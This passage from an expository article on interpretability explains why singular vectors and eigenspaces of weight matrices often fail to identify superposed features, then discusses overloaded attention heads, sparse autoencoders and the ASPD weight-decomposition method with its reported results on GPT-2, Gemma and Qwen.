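For these results to hold, each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other features, so the feature vectors don't have to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which every feature is readable even though many feature vectors are highly correlated, as are many probes. Singular vectors can't match several correlated features at once, so the success of linear probes is no evidence that singular vectors will match the same features.

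### Three features and a flat spectrum

The triangle shows how completely the spectrum can miss the features. The outer product of a vector with itself, aaᵀ, is a matrix that keeps only the part of its input along a. For the three vectors above, the outer products are:

- a₁a₁ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).
- a₂a₂ᵀ has rows (0.25, −0.43) and (−0.43, 0.75).
- a₃a₃ᵀ has rows (0.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75).

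The off-diagonal entries cancel, and the sum has rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). This is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so it multiplies every vector in the plane by 1.5. Every direction is therefore an eigenvector, and the eigenvectors don't distinguish the three feature directions from any others.

Rotating the triangle by any angle gives the same matrix. So do two perpendicular vectors of length 1.22, or four evenly spaced vectors of length 0.87. If we knew that every feature had length 1, we could work out from the sum of the eigenvalues that there were three, but we still wouldn't know where they pointed.

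Large sets of features have nearly the same problem. If a million random unit vectors lie in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the singular values of the feature matrix fall between 30.6 and 32.6, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. Arranging the features randomly lets this many fit, but it also makes the spectrum almost flat.

The same evenness helps in the attention theorem, because the task involves only one pair of features. If a head only has to match a₁ with a₁, the trained matrix is a multiple of a₁a₁ᵀ and doesn't include the other two outer products.

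When a matrix contains all three features, giving them different weights makes the eigenvalues unequal but doesn't necessarily recover the features. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the matrix 3a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + a₃a₃ᵀ has eigenvalues of 3.87 and 2.13. The first eigenvector is 15 degrees from a₁, the strongest feature. The second is 15 degrees from the line through a₃, the weakest. The line through a₂ is 45 degrees from both eigenvectors. The eigenvectors therefore approximate the strongest and weakest features but miss the middle one.

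### What eigenspaces recover

Ivanov and colleagues study the eigenspaces of the frame operator, F = WWᵀ, rather than interpreting single eigenvectors. An eigenspace contains all the directions that share an eigenvalue, so it may be a line, a plane or something larger. F is the sum of each feature's outer product with itself, and its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of W.

Their main example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. F has the eigenvalue 1.5 throughout the plane and 2 along the axis. An SVD would return the axis and two arbitrary directions in the plane, and a labeller might mislabel one of these directions "rock against paper". The eigenspaces are the plane and the axis themselves. Once the feature vectors are known, the eigenspaces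 also show that "rock", "paper" and "scissors" interfere with one another but not with "heads" or "tails".

The researchers describe a feature by calculating the share of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace. "Rock" lies entirely in the plane, so its share there is 1. A feature halfway between the plane and the coin axis would have a share of 0.5 in each.

They also use a measure from the 2022 paper called fractional dimensionality. For a feature w it is

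D = ‖w‖⁴ / Σ(w·wⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all features, including w itself. "Rock" has D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and "heads" has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The five values add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

The total can never exceed the rank of W. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when it reaches the rank, every feature lies in a single eigenspace:

1. The sum in the denominator equals wᵀFw, so D = ‖w‖⁴/(wᵀFw).
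2. Let F⁺ be the inverse of F on the space that the features span. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖w‖⁴ is at most (wᵀFw)(wᵀF⁺w). Each feature's D is therefore at most wᵀF⁺w.
3. These upper limits add up to the rank of W.
4. If the D's also add up to the rank, every D must equal its limit. Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires Fw to be a multiple of w, which makes w an eigenvector of F.

The features therefore divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces, with each group spread evenly over its own subspace. This explains the shapes found in the toy model, which include pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

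The researchers then trained 3,200 toy models that compressed 1,024 features into 16 to 512 dimensions. The total fractional dimensionality was always close to the number of dimensions, but it fell slightly short when features were very rare. In those cases, some features spread over several eigenspaces.

The theorem is correct but sometimes uninformative. If all the features are spread evenly over the whole space, F has a single eigenspace containing every direction. Groups with the same eigenvalue also merge. For example, a second triangle in another perpendicular plane would also have the eigenvalue 1.5, so F would have one four-dimensional eigenspace instead of two planes.

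The eigenvalues don't always determine the shape of a group either. Eight evenly spread features in three dimensions could form a cube or a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted. To tell them apart, we need the dot products between the features, so we need to know the features themselves. F also can't show why features overlap. Marine biology and abstract algebra at opposite ends of a line would look the same in F as heads and tails.

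### From the toy model to real weights

In the toy model, the columns of W are the features by definition. A column of a language model's MLP matrix belongs to a neuron or a residual-stream coordinate, which need not be a feature. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the spectral formulas apply to any matrix. For an ordinary weight matrix, however, the formulas describe how its columns are spread over its eigenspaces. Applying them to features would require finding the features first, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder.

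The researchers acknowledge that they have verified full capacity only in toy models, and that nobody has directly measured whether real features lie in single eigenspaces. As indirect support, they cite the heavy-tailed spectra of trained networks, in which a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. In physics, random matrices with such spectra often have eigenvectors concentrated on a few coordinates. This is weak support, because eigenvectors can be concentrated on a few coordinates without any feature lying in a single eigenspace.

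### Overloaded attention heads

A single weight matrix doesn't need to handle every feature in a model. An attention head may respond to only a few, in which case 64 dimensions could be plenty. Franco and colleagues tested what happens when a head has too few dimensions, using the toy model in which a head learns to match pairs of features. They limited the head to five dimensions and gave it between five and ten pairs to match, with target scores that fell steadily from the first pair to the last.

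When the pairs outnumbered the dimensions, those with the highest targets each kept their own singular vector, while those with the lowest targets all shared the vector with the smallest singular value. The pattern was the same in a head with ten dimensions and up to 20 pairs.

Franco and colleagues conclude that most singular vectors still correspond to features. That is true, but many features may still lack a vector of their own. In a perfect version of this pattern with ten pairs and five singular vectors, four pairs would each have their own vector and the other six would share the fifth. Four fifths of the vectors would then correspond to a single pair, but only two fifths of the pairs would have their own vector.

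A head can confuse feature pairs that share a vector. The shared term of the score is σ(r·u)(v·s), where r is the query token and s is the key token. The head can distinguish two pairs if they lie at opposite ends of u and v, because the product is also positive when both factors are negative. With three or more pairs, at least two must lie at the same end, so the head will match the query feature of one with the key feature of the other.

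Researchers don't know how many features a typical head in a language model has to handle. Franco and colleagues cite research suggesting that having many heads helps keep features apart, which would leave fewer for each head to handle. But if heads in real models behave like the overloaded toy head, the directions with the smallest singular values are the most likely to combine several features, and these directions often matter most for attention in Pythia.

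### Sparse autoencoders

Several methods avoid the limit by not requiring directions to be perpendicular. One is to apply the SVD to blocks of a matrix, but the boundaries between the blocks are unrelated to features. Sparse autoencoders instead assume that only a few features are active at a time.

This assumption can solve the triangle problem. If only one of the three features is active at a time, the activations lie along three rays, which a sparse method can find even though the activations vary equally overall in every direction. If all three features were always active, with independent strengths that followed a bell curve centred on zero, the activations would form a round cloud with no trace of the triangle, so no method could recover the features from the activations alone.

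The theory of compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery of the feature strengths if the feature vectors are known and suitably arranged. A sparse autoencoder must also learn the vectors, and it estimates each strength in a simpler way, usually with a weighted sum, an offset and a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues prove that, for features that are either on or off, adding an offset and a nonlinear function to a linear probe doesn't greatly increase the number of features that fit. An autoencoder of this type could therefore learn the right directions and still misidentify which features are active.

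Sparsity doesn't guarantee meaning either. Suppose the model represents a dog as a + b and a cat as a + c, where a stands for "animal". A dictionary containing a, b and c needs two entries to describe each animal, while one containing a + b and a + c needs only one. The second gives sparser descriptions but has no entry for "animal". Researchers have found a related effect, feature absorption, in real dictionaries: a general feature stays inactive on examples that a more specific one covers. Franco and colleagues cite this work when discussing the drawbacks of sparse autoencoders.

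A dictionary may also split one behaviour across many entries. In a study that Ivanov and colleagues cite, researchers had to remove 2,538 dictionary features to change whether a version of Gemma 2 refused requests, and backup features became active when others were suppressed. Ivanov and colleagues take this as a sign that the arrangement of features matters as well as their individual directions.

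### Decomposing weights with the help of activations

Parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix into read–write pairs like those of the SVD, but the pairs can overlap and outnumber the matrix's dimensions. The difficulty is that any matrix has infinitely many such splits. For example, 1.5 times the identity is the sum of the triangle's three outer products, and also of infinitely many other sets of outer products.

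Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to choose among the splits. Their method, ASPD, learns a dictionary of features and a set of weight components together:

1. An encoder turns a residual-stream activation into a list of feature strengths, of which about 32 are non-zero for each token.
2. Each feature switches one weight component on or off. A component reads a direction v and writes a direction u.
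3. Training requires the features to rebuild the activation, and the active components to reproduce the output of the original matrix.

ASPD assumes that a few features explain each activation and that those features can determine which parts of the weights are in use. It doesn't require the components to add up to the original matrix. In the triangle example, the components 1.5a₁a₁ᵀ, 1.5a₂a₂ᵀ and 1.5a₃a₃ᵀ reproduce the output perfectly if exactly one feature is active, but their sum is 2.25 times the identity, while the matrix is 1.5 times the identity. ASPD therefore decomposes what the matrix does on typical inputs, and the result may not hold for unusual ones.

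Interference also remains when someone edits the weights. Subtracting the first component from the matrix removes the output for a₁, as intended, but changes the output for a₂ from 1.5a₂ to 1.5a₂ + 0.75a₁. Perpendicular components would avoid this side effect, but they couldn't represent three features in a plane.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three language models. They gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They compared ASPD with a transcoder and with VPD, the method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A transcoder learns sparse features that reproduce a layer's output, while VPD learns partly from the model's final output.

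| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

ASPD's components are clearly easier to recognise than VPD's, at least in these three matrices. However, VPD had previously been demonstrated only on a four-layer model, so the larger models were a hard test for it. The comparison also left out the SVD. Cao and colleagues describe earlier SVD-based methods as limited in interpretability, but their experiments don't show how much better ASPD is than singular vectors.

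They also removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the change was confined to that feature. In Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random ASPD components, while the transcoder's edits were 2.5 times as well targeted as removing random transcoder components. These ratios exaggerate the difference between the methods, because the raw scores were almost equal, at 0.053 for ASPD and 0.050 for the transcoder. Most of ASPD's advantage came from its random edits being less well targeted.

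In a more detailed study, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small into 6,144 components each, eight times the width of the residual stream. They recovered known steps in identifying the indirect object, including detecting repeated names. Removing one pair of query and key components largely suppressed the attention pattern they had linked to it. In an MLP, a component that responded to NBC, ABC and Fox fed into another that was active across news-related text. But some components were coarser than the mechanism required, such as one that represented "token following a name" when the task needs something closer to "token after John".

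No theorem shows that ASPD's components match the model's own features, as one does for the SVD in a simplified attention head. ASPD uses the same entry for a feature and a component, so the link between them is built into the method and doesn't prove that the model links them. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output, and asked a language model to rate from 1 to 3 how well each component's meaning matched that of the output feature it affected most. These pairs scored 1.02 points higher than random pairs in GPT-2, 0.61 higher in Qwen and only 0.30 higher in Gemma. In the Gemma matrix, knowing when a component is active therefore only weakly indicates the meaning of what it writes.
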